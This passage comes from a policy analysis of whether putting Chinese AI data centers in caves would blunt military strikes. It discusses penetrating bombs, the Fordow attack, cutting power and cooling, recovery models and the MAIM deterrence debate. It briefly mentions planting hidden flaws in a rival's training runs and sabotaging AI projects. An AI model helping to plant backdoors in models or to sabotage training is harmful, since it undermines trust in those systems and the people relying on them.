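The explosion then cracks and shakes the rock beyond the point where the bomb stopped. This adds only a little to the bomb's reach, because the distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive's weight. Doubling that distance takes about eight times as much explosive, while a builder can double the rock cover by choosing a bigger hill or digging farther into it.

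*Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons*, a 2005 US National Research Council study for Congress, concluded that many of the most important buried targets were beyond the reach of conventional weapons, so only nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy them. A nuclear weapon that exploded a few meters underground would still throw up fallout, and near a city it could kill as many people as a surface explosion of the same power. The GBU-57, a conventional bomb that entered service after the study, can reach some sites that earlier ones could not, but a few hundred meters of granite still protects against it.

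These figures can't be applied to Tencent's tunnels, because the thickness and strength of the rock above them are not public.

### The attack on Fordow

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain near Qom. Published estimates usually put its halls 80 to 90 meters below the surface. In May 2025 it held about 2,700 centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas to separate its lighter atoms from its heavier ones.

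On June 22, 2025, seven American B-2 stealth bombers flew for about 18 hours from Missouri to Iran. They dropped 14 GBU-57 bombs, 12 on the enrichment plant at Fordow and two on the one at Natanz. The 12 Fordow bombs weighed over 160 metric tons in total. More than 125 aircraft took part in the operation, including fighters, refueling tankers and surveillance planes. Israel had already spent nine days attacking Iran's air defenses, and American officials reported no shots fired at the bombers on their way in.

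Preparing the strike on Fordow took much longer than the flight. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that a specialist at a Pentagon agency began studying the site in 2009 and was later joined by a colleague. They examined its geology, its construction and the equipment going into it. An attacker might not have studied a commercial cave in comparable detail if it had only recently begun to worry about it.

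Officials disagreed from the first day about the results of the strikes. President Trump said the enrichment sites were "completely and totally obliterated". In a leaked preliminary report, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated with low confidence that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back only a few months. The CIA's director then said they had destroyed several key facilities, which would take years to rebuild. In early July the Pentagon put the delay at one to two years.

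Some of the disagreement arose because the estimates in months and years concern how soon Iran could have enough material for a bomb, which depends on its uranium stockpile and any hidden centrifuges as well as the condition of Fordow. There was more agreement about the plant itself. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said within days that the plant's centrifuges were no longer operational. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that nobody knew exactly what had happened at Fordow but that the plant was "seriously and heavily damaged".

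Inspectors could have resolved more of this, but Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and they had not been back inside Fordow when war broke out again in February 2026. Trump said one reason for the war was that Iran was trying to rebuild its nuclear program. But a few weeks later, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the Senate in written testimony that Iran had made no effort to restore its enrichment capability since the 2025 strikes. If Gabbard was right, Fordow enriched no uranium in the little over eight months between the strikes and the new war. It is unclear how much of that was due to damage and how much to Iran's fear of provoking another attack.

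### Where the comparison with China fails

Centrifuges are much easier to break than servers. A centrifuge's rotor spins about a thousand times a second, and it tears itself apart if a shock pushes it against its casing. Grossi's confidence about Fordow rested partly on this sensitivity to vibration, since an attack that failed to collapse the halls could still have wrecked the centrifuges.

Computers tolerate more shock. Dell's specifications for typical servers allow brief shocks of 6 times the force of gravity while running and 71 times while switched off. A large AI cabinet full of liquid and heavy copper may be less robust than a single server, and a violent enough shock would break its pipes and connectors. But engineers can isolate computers from shock. The buildings inside Cheyenne Mountain, an American command center designed to survive a nuclear attack, stand on more than a thousand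 steel springs. An attack like the one on Fordow might therefore leave many of the accelerators in a well-built cave intact.

A sudden power cut does far more damage to centrifuges than to servers. After Israeli strikes cut the electricity at Natanz in June 2025, Grossi told the BBC that the loss of power had probably badly damaged or destroyed most of the roughly 15,000 centrifuges underground. Servers that lose power turn off. They may lose recent work, and a few will fail to restart.

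On the other hand, a buried AI cluster depends much more on the outside world than Fordow did. Fordow's centrifuges probably needed no more than a few megawatts, while a cluster with 64,000 of Huawei's newest accelerators needs over 100. Generating the power and getting rid of the heat inside a mountain is fairly easy at a few megawatts, but not at over 100.

Reaching a site in China would also be far harder than reaching Fordow. The Pentagon's annual reports describe a dense network of radars, fighters and long-range missiles that covers the Chinese mainland and extends about 550 kilometers beyond its coast. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia are hundreds of kilometers inland. The strike on Fordow came after nine days of attacks on Iran's air defenses, and a similar campaign against China's would itself be a major war.

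Suitable aircraft are also scarce. The B-2 is the only bomber the United States has used to deliver the GBU-57 in combat, and the fleet has 19 aircraft, each able to carry two of the bombs. If all 19 reached their targets, they could drop 38 bombs, enough for three attacks on the scale of Fordow. But some are always undergoing maintenance. Losing even a few over China would reduce the United States' ability to threaten other deeply buried targets for years.

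Finally, Iran had no nuclear weapons, while the Pentagon estimated that China had just over 600 warheads in 2024 and would have over 1,000 by 2030. An American president could not be certain that China would keep to its policy of not using them first if the United States bombed targets deep inside the country. This risk matters more than whether the bombs could penetrate the rock, because the United States could attack Fordow knowing that Iran's worst response would be limited, but could not assume the same of China.

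### Stopping a site without destroying it

Military planners have long known that they can't collapse every bunker. In *Deeply Buried Facilities* (2000), Eric Sepp of the US Air Force argued that they should instead consider how to stop such a site from doing its job, which strategists call functional defeat. A data center can't run without power or cooling even if its chips are undamaged, just as a command post is useless if it can't send orders, even if everyone inside is safe.

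The Modern War Institute's article notes that data centers depend on local power, water and data links, which an attacker can also target. Server halls inside a hill still need all three, though losing some would cause problems sooner than losing others.

Losing outside network links matters least for training, which could continue for some time if the data and staff were already on site. Users would stop getting answers to their questions at once, unless another site took over.

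Electricity is more urgent, but an operator can store fuel and generate its own power. Heat rejection is the hardest to do without, because a site can't store its heat for long. In halls of the size sketched earlier for a 100 MW site, the air would warm by about half a degree per second if nothing else absorbed the heat. The computers would slow down and then shut themselves off, probably within minutes.

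A buried site could lose its computing power without damage to its halls if an attacker destroyed its outdoor equipment. This might not require the largest bombs, because outdoor equipment is no stronger at a cave than at an ordinary data center. The attacker would still have to get through or around China's air defenses, and the risk of retaliation would be nearly as great as if the halls themselves were attacked.

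Interruptions can also be brief. In May 1999, NATO short-circuited parts of Serbia's power grid without destroying them, and about 70 percent of the country lost electricity. Engineers restored most of the power within about a day. NATO attacked again and later that month switched to ordinary explosives, which did longer-lasting damage.

### Backups and survivors

The first defense against an interruption is a backup supply. At the rate worked out earlier, a 100 MW site would need nearly 5,000 cubic meters of diesel to run for a week, or about two Olympic swimming pools. China could certainly dig tanks of that size. But stored fuel only helps if the cooling still works, so a site with a month of fuel would still go down on the first day if its outdoor coolers failed then.

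A well-chosen site can remove some of these weaknesses. A data center inside an underground hydropower station, like the small one at Lianghekou, has generators and river water close by. It still depends on the dam and the river, but the law of war gives dams special protection because their collapse can kill many civilians.

Another defense is to install more outdoor equipment than the site needs, spread it out and put some of it behind concrete. A site with twice the coolers it needs can lose half of them and keep running. Coolers cost little compared with a billion dollars' worth of chips, so this may be a better use of money than a thicker roof. But redundancy also has limits, as AWS found when the strikes hit more of its zones than its design allowed for.

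The UAE seems to have drawn similar conclusions. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), it is reconsidering a 5 GW AI project originally planned as a single campus. Officials now expect to spread most of it across the country, build some of it underground, and perhaps put the most sensitive data inside mountains. They are also likely to add air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. The sources are anonymous, and G42, the company in charge, maintains that work is going as planned. Still, the reported changes suggest that officials who have seen drones hit data centers nearby want to protect power and cooling as well as the halls.

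The strongest objection to functional defeat is that the chips survive, so work can resume. AI developers are used to restarting interrupted work. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, but still kept the cluster productive over 90 percent of the time. Restarting after a total loss of power would take longer, probably days, because staff would have to check the cooling pipes, replace failed parts and bring thousands of machines back online in the right order.

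Destroying chips can cause a much larger loss of computing than interrupting them. If a cluster of 64,000 accelerators is down for a month, its owner loses about 1.9 million chip-days. If an attacker destroys the chips and replacing them takes a year, the owner loses over 23 million chip-days. To do the same harm through interruptions alone, the attacker would have to keep the site down for the whole year, which could mean attacking again after each repair.

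### How long repairs take in Ukraine

Ukraine provides the best recent evidence on repairs under attack, because Russia has bombed its power system since October 2022. Much of the damage has been short-lived. On November 23, 2022, a missile attack disconnected every nuclear power plant in Ukrainian-held territory from the grid. The plants were unharmed, and within about two days they were supplying power again. Operators can often reroute electricity around a damaged substation in hours or days.

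Replacing large equipment takes far longer. Ukraine lost about 9 GW of generating capacity to Russian attacks in the spring of 2024, roughly half of what it needs on a cold winter day. DTEK, the country's largest private power company, lost about 90 percent of its capacity and spent months repairing only part of it. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Ukraine's Energy Security and the Coming Winter* (2024) that about half of the country's large substations had been damaged.

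Transformers are the worst bottleneck. The same agency found in 2025 that buyers worldwide could wait up to four years for a large one. Ukraine has replaced transformers faster by using spare units and foreign donations. It has also surrounded many of them with sandbags, wire cages filled with stone, and concrete shelters. These barriers can stop fragments and many drones, but usually not a direct hit from a large missile.

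A Chinese operator would have several advantages in restoring a site. China makes more transformers than any other country, and a single data center needs only a few. The government could also give an important cluster priority over other users. A site would probably be down for hours or days if grid operators could reroute its power supply, and for weeks or a few months if workers had to replace its transformers or most of its outdoor cooling. A private operator without spare parts could take longer.

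Ukraine's experience also shows the risk of relying too much on quick repairs. Russia struck the same power plants and substations repeatedly, and each round used up spare parts and exhausted repair crews. An attacker able to keep striking a Chinese data center could keep it out of action in the same way, but it is doubtful that anyone could sustain such a campaign against a nuclear-armed country.

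### What an attacker could know afterward

An attacker who wants to stop a rival's AI program also needs to know whether the attack worked. Satellites can show surface damage but not the condition of the chips and data inside. Even with access to the sites, AWS took over six months to conclude that it could not recover its customers' data.

An attacker may also not know what a data center's computers are used for. According to RUSI's commentary, it is highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the data centers it hit. Cloud companies don't publish where each customer's work runs, and they can move it elsewhere. An attacker could therefore correctly identify and disable a data center but barely affect the program it wanted to stop.

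An attacker can't see the halls of a deep site, as the arguments over Fordow show, but can detect the heat that a large cluster gives off. If the outdoor cooling equipment goes cold, the computers have almost certainly stopped. The attacker would then know that the site was down, but not whether the chips were broken or whether the owner could restart them the following week.

The table compares three kinds of AI data center. "Shallow" means within the published reach of penetrating bombs, and "deep" means covered by well over 100 meters of hard rock. Fordow falls between the two. The times are rough estimates based on the Gulf and Ukrainian cases and assume the attacker doesn't strike again.

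| Type of site | Needed to destroy the computers | Needed to interrupt them | Likely time out of service | Confidence in the damage assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Light weapons can wreck a hall, but a large campus would take many | Damage to the building, a fire, or loss of outside power or cooling | Days after a power cut; six months or more after a serious fire | High for the building, lower for the chips and data |
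| Shallow | Heavy penetrating bombs and aircraft that can deliver them | Loss of outside power or cooling | Hours to a few months if interrupted; a year or more if the halls collapse | Moderate for the halls, high for whether the site is running |
| Deep | Probably beyond any conventional bomb | Loss of outside power or cooling, as at a shallow site | Hours to a few months | Low for the halls, high for whether the site is running |

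## How much protected computing would blunt an attack

A national AI program could survive the loss of many sites if enough computing remained elsewhere and new chips kept arriving. With a steady supply of chips, protecting as much as 30 percent of China's AI computing would shorten its recovery from a single attack by less than two months. If the supply stopped, the same protection would leave China with nearly four times as much computing as it would have without protection.

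### A model of strikes on AI computing

A 2026 computer model estimates how long attacks on AI computing would delay the United States or China in developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. It combines researcher Romeo Dean's forecast of world computing growth with Epoch AI's data on where the computers are. A separate model of software progress, from the AI Futures Project, estimates how quickly researchers with that much computing would find better algorithms. An algorithm that halves the computing needed for a result counts as doubling the computing.

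In the model, China has about 14 percent of the world's AI computing at first and 9 percent by the time of the attack. This drop is based on the assumption that the United States partly closes off legal imports, smuggling and rented computing abroad. Data on individual Chinese sites are sparse, so the model's estimate of how concentrated computing is in China is less reliable than its estimate for the United States.

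The smallest simulated strikes hit either the largest data centers or the factories that make advanced chips. Medium strikes hit both. In the largest strikes, the attacker also destroys 90 percent of the computing that comes online each month.

Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's computing once has little effect on its schedule for superintelligence, because new chips soon replace the lost ones. Hitting the chip factories causes a delay nearly ten times longer at its peak, but works best early, before the defender has installed the chips it needs. Medium strikes stay effective for longer, and continuing strikes do the most damage. Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. The medium and largest campaigns would involve several dozen targets in a country with nuclear weapons.

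The defender can also pool its surviving computing. In the model, the government gives 90 percent of it to the leading developer, which stops serving customers and uses its whole share for research. This nearly offsets a medium strike. After an attack on the factories alone, the leading developer can end up with more computing than it would have had without the attack.

These results assume that the defender spends as much as it needs to stay on schedule, although private investors may not want to pay for buildings under attack. The model varies how much computing the attacker destroys, whether it hits factories, whether it keeps attacking, and whether the defender pools the computing that survives. It doesn't vary hardening, but hardening limits how much an attacker can destroy, so simple arithmetic can show its effect.

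### A worked example

Suppose a share h of China's AI computing is so well protected that all of it survives, and an attack destroys 90 percent of the rest. The surviving share is

S = h + 0.1 × (1 − h)

If China protects none of its computing, 10 percent of it survives the attack. If it protects 10 percent, 19 percent survives, and if it protects 30 percent, 37 percent survives.

The time China needs to return to its old level depends on how fast its stock of computing was growing. If the stock would have multiplied by g in a year, then after t years new chips have added g^t − 1 times the old stock. Setting S + g^t − 1 equal to 1 gives the recovery time in years:

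t = ln(2 − S) / ln(g)

Official figures provide a value of g for China. The industry ministry counted 2,185 exaflops of intelligent computing capacity at the end of June 2026 (Xinhua, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*, 2026), about 2.8 times the 788 it reported a year earlier (Huanqiu, *2025中国算力大会*, 2025). A second official count grew 50.9 percent in the first half of 2026 (Internet Info Agency, 2026), equivalent to a 2.3-fold increase over a full year.

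The first two recovery times in the table are based on the ministry's growth rate. For repeated strikes, the assumptions are that the attacker also destroys 90 percent of unprotected new chips and China protects the same share of new chips as of old ones. The stock is then S × g^t, and recovery takes ln(1/S)/ln(g) years. The last column is for a case where China's only new chips come from Huawei and use Chinese memory.

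| Share protected | Share surviving | Recovery after one strike, normal supply | Recovery under repeated strikes, normal supply | Recovery after one strike, Huawei chips with Chinese memory only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 7.6 months | 27 months | 39 months |
| 10% | 19% | 7.0 months | 20 months | 35 months |
| 30% | 37% | 5.7 months | 12 months | 27 months |

Protecting chips would make little difference after a single strike if supply continued as normal. Even if an attacker destroyed every AI chip in China, the country would return to its old level in about eight months, the time its stock takes to double. At the slower official growth rate, recovery would take between 7.1 and 9.4 months, and protecting 30 percent of the chips would still save only a little over two months.

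Once China returned to its old level, it would still be behind its old schedule, but that gap shrinks too. With no protection, China would be 4.6 months behind schedule a year after the attack and 1.5 months behind after two years. The same effect makes one-time strikes so weak in the 2026 model.

Repeated strikes are different because they also destroy most of the replacements. Protecting 30 percent then brings recovery forward by 15 months. But the protected halls need room for new chips, so an already full cave would help much less.

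### What happens if the supply of chips stops

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria estimates that the AI chips located in China have as much computing power as about 1.8 million Nvidia H100s. Half of this comes from chips that Chinese companies designed, and half from foreign chips that buyers imported legally or smuggled in.

Many of the Chinese chips also contain foreign parts. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, but about 510,000 of those depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smugglers brought in. It expects the stockpile to run out the same year. The remaining 990,000 can use Chinese memory. Each has about half the computing power of an H100, so together they amount to roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents a year.

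At that rate, rebuilding a stock of 1.8 million would take 27 to 39 months, as shown in the table's last column. Other Chinese manufacturers would shorten this somewhat. DIGITIMES forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship a total of 2.12 million accelerators in 2026, which implies about 600,000 from Huawei's competitors, and most of their chips are weaker. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to reach around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, even with only Chinese memory. That would halve these times.

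An attacker's government could reduce China's chip imports without a military strike. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that a US rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, about four times what China could make itself in 2026, measured by computing power. Washington could withdraw that permission in a crisis. Few of these chips may have arrived, however. Forkast reports that the United States approved sales to ten Chinese firms in May 2026, but that the deals then stalled while the firms waited for Beijing's approval.

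If no new chips arrived, China would have only the chips that survived the attack. A job that would have occupied the whole fleet for a month would take ten months with 10 percent of the chips, just over five with 19 percent, and under three with 37 percent. Protected chips would make up about half of the surviving chips if China had protected 10 percent of its computing, and about four-fifths if it had protected 30 percent. With normal supply, they would soon be a small part of a much larger stock.

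A war would probably be closer to the case with little or no chip supply. A government willing to bomb data centers deep inside China would have little reason to keep selling it chips, and might well attack its chip factories too. Protection is therefore worth more than it appears from the first recovery column. But protecting data centers doesn't protect the factories, which determine how long the shortage lasts.

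### Why the largest surviving cluster matters

Computing isn't all interchangeable, although the percentages are calculated as if it were. If the surviving tenth of China's mid-2026 stock could work as one machine at 40 percent of its peak speed, it would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 13 days. In practice, the surviving chips would be a mixture of Nvidia, Huawei and other makes, scattered across many sites with slow links between them.

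Mixed hardware is a serious obstacle. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, but never completed a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. A government that seized every surviving chip would face the same problem on a larger scale while also repairing bomb damage.

A protected cluster avoids much of this because its chips are already connected and its software already works. A cluster of 100,000 of Huawei's newest accelerators would be about 2 percent of the national total and could fit in one to three caves the size of Tencent's. At 40 percent of its peak speed, it would complete 10^26 operations in about two months. Protecting that cluster could be more useful for training the next model than protecting 10 percent of the country's computing in dozens of small shelters.

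China has other reasons to build clusters this large. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, predicts that China will concentrate its chips in clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one Chinese developer can nearly match the American ones.

Pooling the surviving computing can make up for a large loss if the leading developer starts with a small share. Suppose the developer has a fifth of China's AI computing before an attack. If 19 percent of the national total survives and the developer gets 90 percent of that, it has 17 percent of the pre-attack total, almost as much as before. With no protected sites, it would have 9 percent. The actual share of China's leading developer isn't public.

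### Protecting a model is easier than protecting its successor

A finished AI model consists mainly of its weights, or parameters. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on one large drive. The extra data needed to resume an unfinished training run might bring that to 10 or 20 terabytes. The code is tiny by comparison, and a few racks of ordinary storage could hold the processed training text.

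Copies of all this could be kept in several small vaults, and Tencent's tunnels were built for this kind of storage, so an attack on data centers would be unlikely to destroy every copy. The ease of copying also creates a risk, because a rival may be able to steal the weights, as Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out. Each additional copy would also have to be guarded.

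Running the model takes more hardware than storing it, but not much if there are few users. The best-equipped version of Huawei's latest chip has 144 gigabytes of memory, so 14 of them can hold a trillion weights at two bytes each. A cabinet of 64 chips could run the model for a military headquarters. It draws about 100 kilowatts, and almost any usable cave could provide the power and cooling it needs.

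Training a successor with 10^26 operations would take the 64 chips in that cabinet about 250 years at the speeds assumed above. A modest cave can therefore preserve a country's existing AI capabilities, but not its ability to develop better AI. Most public evidence about China's caves concerns data storage and does not show that AI development could continue there after an attack.

The files preserve some of the progress made before the attack. If researchers had found a method that halved the computing needed for training, they would still have it afterward, and a surviving 19 percent of chips could do the training that once required 38 percent. The 2026 model includes this effect, which is one reason the delays it estimates are short. But the researchers would also have to survive, and they normally live outside the protected site.

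Rock doesn't protect against malicious code either. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that an attacker could plant hidden flaws in a rival's training runs, or merely claim to have done so, leaving the rival unable to trust its own models for military work. If the tampering happened before the files reached the vault, the copies stored there would contain the flaws too.

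### What protection costs each side

*To MAIM or not to MAIM* proposes that countries deter attacks by making their systems harder to disable. Whether caves would deter attacks depends on how much China would have to spend on them and how much harder they would make the attacker's task.

Ten percent of China's AI computing in mid-2026 was about 220 exaflops. Providing that much computing with Huawei's newest accelerators would take around 440,000 chips, worth about $9 billion at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each. The chips would draw nearly 700 MW and need four to 14 caves the size of Tencent's. If building underground cost twice as much as building an ordinary data center, as in the earlier example, it would add about $4 billion.

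Delay could be expensive. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100 MW American data center a year late would cost over $500 million across its lifetime, or more than 5 percent of its value. For 700 MW, the cost would be $3.5 billion, although a Chinese operator short of chips might lose less. Delaney, who treats the United States as the defender, argues that building hardened sites could take so much time, effort and money that the rival catches up.

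China would also have to keep spending to protect the same share of its computing. If its total stock of computing keeps growing 2.8-fold a year and it adds no protected computing, a protected share of 10 percent falls to under 4 percent within a year. Putting newer chips in the same caves would help, because each generation does more work per watt, but that alone wouldn't keep up with such fast growth.

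Moving chips deep underground would greatly blunt an attack meant to destroy them. An American long-range cruise missile costs a few million dollars at most, while a 100 MW surface site can hold over a billion dollars' worth of hardware. Enough rock would put the same chips beyond the reach of cruise missiles, and perhaps of the heaviest penetrating bombs too.

Interrupting the site would still be much cheaper because its outdoor equipment is exposed, but the chips would survive.

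On these figures, a few billion dollars is a reasonable price for making 440,000 chips very hard to destroy. But that price doesn't measure how much the protection would add to the attacker's losses in a war. Most of those losses would come from fighting China at all, and they would be nearly the same whether the computers were underground or on the surface.

### Hardening compared with spare chips and air defense

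China could instead buy more chips than it needs and accept losing most of them. If an attacker could always destroy 90 percent of unprotected chips, this would cost far more than protecting some of them. China would need to expand its whole fleet by 90 percent to have 19 percent of today's computing left after an attack. Protecting a tenth of the existing fleet would achieve the same result and add 1.6 to 3.1 percent to the fleet's cost, based on the earlier estimates of what building underground adds.

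That comparison understates the value of spare capacity, however. An attacker with a limited number of weapons might not be able to destroy 90 percent of a larger, more dispersed fleet. Spare chips can also do useful work in peacetime, while hardening helps only in an attack. China's main difficulty is getting the chips, which is also why losing them would be so damaging.

Xinhua reports that China's computing facilities were running at 71.4 percent of capacity in mid-2026, so some capacity was idle. The figure covers all kinds of computing and doesn't show how many AI accelerators were free. Idle machines on the surface are also as easy to destroy as those in use.

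Chinese companies could also fall back on computing they rent abroad, which bombing China wouldn't destroy. The ChinaTalk estimate puts this at about 1 million H100-equivalents, over a third of the total available to them. If 90 percent of the domestic computing were destroyed, China would still have about 42 percent of its combined domestic and foreign total, but only 6 percent if the foreign owners also cut off access. Zakaria doubts that this foreign computing is much use for large-scale training because of the delay in signals from China. That seems too pessimistic, since the chips in a training run mostly communicate with one another within the same data center.

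Air defense reduces the share of unprotected computing that an attacker can destroy. If it cut that share from 90 to 80 percent, a fifth of the computing would survive without any caves. Protecting 11 percent of the computing would achieve the same result if the attacker still destroyed 90 percent of the rest. Air defense would also help protect chip factories, power plants and outdoor cooling equipment, which a cave does not.

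Missile defenses can run out quickly, though. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the United States has only 44 interceptors against long-range ballistic missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of success. Firing four at each missile would give about a 96 percent chance of stopping it, if the attempts are independent, but the supply would be gone after 11 missiles. These are American figures for one difficult kind of target, not an estimate of how well China could stop bombers or cruise missiles.

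Air defense is easier when the computing is concentrated, because one set of launchers can cover a lot of it. In *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect huge AI campuses to become high-value targets and new data center regions to change defense planning. China's AI computing is already fairly concentrated by region, with nearly 90 percent of it in eight national hubs, according to Internet Info Agency. Each hub is a large region with many sites, so eight attacks wouldn't necessarily destroy it all.

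China's most sensible combination would probably be one or two protected training clusters, several vaults for models and data, and air defense for the rest. Protecting a large share of its AI computing would cost far more, and much of that computing is used to answer customers' questions, which matters less to a long-term AI program.

### What is unknown about China

The most obvious gap is the protected share, h, which is close to zero on public evidence. The only accelerators publicly known to be inside a Chinese hill are the 2,000 at Lianghekou. They make up less than 0.1% of the national total, and nothing shows that they would survive an attack. A secret military cluster could raise h, but each percentage point would take over 40,000 of Huawei's newest chips.

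China's total computing is also uncertain. Zakaria estimates it at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, at home and abroad, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk article reaches the same figure by working backward from how much computing Chinese AI companies need, but it relies heavily on guesswork. The range is wide partly because of smuggling, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025.

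Even less is public about how the computing is distributed. Global Times, citing the National Data Administration, reports that China had built 42 large AI clusters by the end of 2025, but it is unclear how much of the country's computing they contain. If a few clusters hold most of the computing, destroying 90 percent of it would be much easier than if it is spread evenly over hundreds of sites. CSIS expects China to hide both its strengths and its weaknesses in computing, so the distribution may remain unknown.

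The 90 percent in the worked example is an assumption. Nobody has tried to destroy a large country's AI computing, and the result would depend on air defenses, the quality of the attacker's intelligence and how long the war lasted. Hacking is also a danger. In a model of two rival countries, described in Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, each side can degrade the other's computing, power, water, data and workforce by physical attack or by hacking.

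Estimates of China's own chip production also differ widely. IFP estimates that a million H200s, the main chips covered by the US export rule, equal four times China's output, which implies that China can make only about 250,000 H100-equivalents a year. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone is 880,000 in 2026, including chips with foreign memory. Replacing 90 percent of the computing on China's territory would take more than six years at the lower rate and less than two at the higher rate. Protected chips would therefore be irreplaceable for a much shorter time at the higher rate.

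## Whether hardening makes conflict less or more likely

If most of the chips in a cave would survive an attack, a rival has less reason to strike. But a rival that learns of the cave during construction may strike before it is finished. Most of the published debate about these two effects concerns MAIM, the proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable, so its supporters warn against hardening, while several of its critics recommend hardening.

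### What MAIM assumes

Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed MAIM in March 2025. Their argument depends on four premises:

1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could overpower its rivals, perhaps even by neutralizing their nuclear weapons.
2. Those rivals would see the danger coming and would rather risk a conflict than accept it.
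3. AI projects are exposed enough for rivals to disable them, by means that range from corrupting a training run to bombing a data center.
4. The leading state would rather slow down or negotiate than risk a major war.

Delaney has roughly estimated the odds for a similar version, in which China sabotages an American project. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. Delaney doubts the last step partly because American developers might carry on in hardened underground data centers.

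The United States would be the potential attacker of Chinese cave data centers, and its motive is weaker than China's would be for attacking American ones. China has a much smaller share of the world's AI computing than the United States, so an American president has less reason to expect a Chinese cluster to reach superintelligence first. But a country that is ahead can also fear losing its lead. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* considers whether states might go to war either to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves or to deny them to others.

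The third premise may not stay true. The largest campuses are too big and hot to bury easily, but a 100 MW cluster is not. In a comment on Wildeford's essay, a reader who defends MAIM accepts that this vulnerability could disappear and thinks states should work to preserve it. The reader suggests that states could agree not to harden their AI sites, or that one state could threaten to sabotage any large underground data center another tried to build.

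### Building far from cities

MAIM's supporters advise states to build data centers in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer civilians. Hardening, by contrast, makes an attack less likely to work. Delaney recommends remote sites to readers who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, and early hardening to readers who prefer the race.

China already has both surface and hardened data centers, built for other reasons. Ulanqab's surface data centers are close to what MAIM's supporters want. Tencent's tunnels are also inland, but they are hardened. Bombing the AI computing center in Beijing's Chaoyang District, by contrast, would endanger many people who have nothing to do with AI.

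A government could deliberately put a data center in a city. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of the American research organization RAND notes that states sometimes place likely targets near civilians so that an attack looks more likely to escalate. This might deter an attacker, but it uses civilians as a shield. If the data center is a military objective, the law of war requires states to avoid placing it near civilians where feasible.

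Putting data centers in remote places could make a small attack more likely, even if it made that attack less likely to turn into a large war. An attacker might go ahead with a strike it expected to kill a dozen people when it would have rejected one it expected to kill thousands.

### Hardening as a hostile signal

Hendrycks and Khoja warn states against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They argue that an opaque and heavily hardened race would lead to panic. A government that can no longer stop a rival's project has to trust the rival's intentions, and the United States and China have little trust in each other.

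They also expect hardening to slow the builder, because it diverts resources from research even if nobody attacks. For China, the extra cost looks small, and digging would not necessarily delay a developer that is already waiting for chips.

Finally, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state hardens its AI project after rivals have demanded transparency, offered talks and carried out limited sabotage, this would be "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. But a government with purely defensive aims would probably respond to sabotage in the same way. The UAE is reportedly planning to put part of its AI project underground because Iranian drones hit data centers on its territory, and it is very unlikely to be seeking world domination. A refusal to allow any inspection would be better evidence of bad intentions than hardening.

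Tencent's tunnels don't fit the argument, because the company dug them in 2017, years before anyone proposed MAIM or asked China for transparency about AI.

### Protection as a deterrent

The case for hardening draws on the Cold War. Once the United States and the Soviet Union had missiles that could survive a surprise attack, neither could escape retaliation by striking first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM gets this history backward, because nuclear peace depended on any first strike failing, while MAIM depends on keeping a first strike possible.

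Mazarr, who also works at RAND, proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Because neither would fully trust the promise, the United States would also hide, disperse, harden and actively defend parts of its AI infrastructure. The same reasoning would justify China protecting its own infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict, without trying to win the race or slow it.

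Mueller explains in Kreps and colleagues that protection has an advantage over threats, which work only if the other side believes them. A thick roof protects the chips whatever the other side believes. Most protective measures also add little offensive power, so they should frighten a rival less than new missiles would.

Mueller also describes the drawbacks of hardening. The builder has to spend the money in advance, and an attacker can target whatever remains exposed, which in China would include chip factories and outdoor cooling equipment. Even a poor chance of success may tempt an attacker if the attempt takes few resources and carries little risk. That might be true of hacking a data center in Guizhou, though it would never be true of bombing the province.

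A state can also protect its computers by threatening severe retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could combine such a threat with hardening and secrecy, but admit this would be risky. The reader who defends MAIM calls the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilizing. China's nuclear weapons already give it much of this protection, whether its data centers are in caves or on the surface.

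### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

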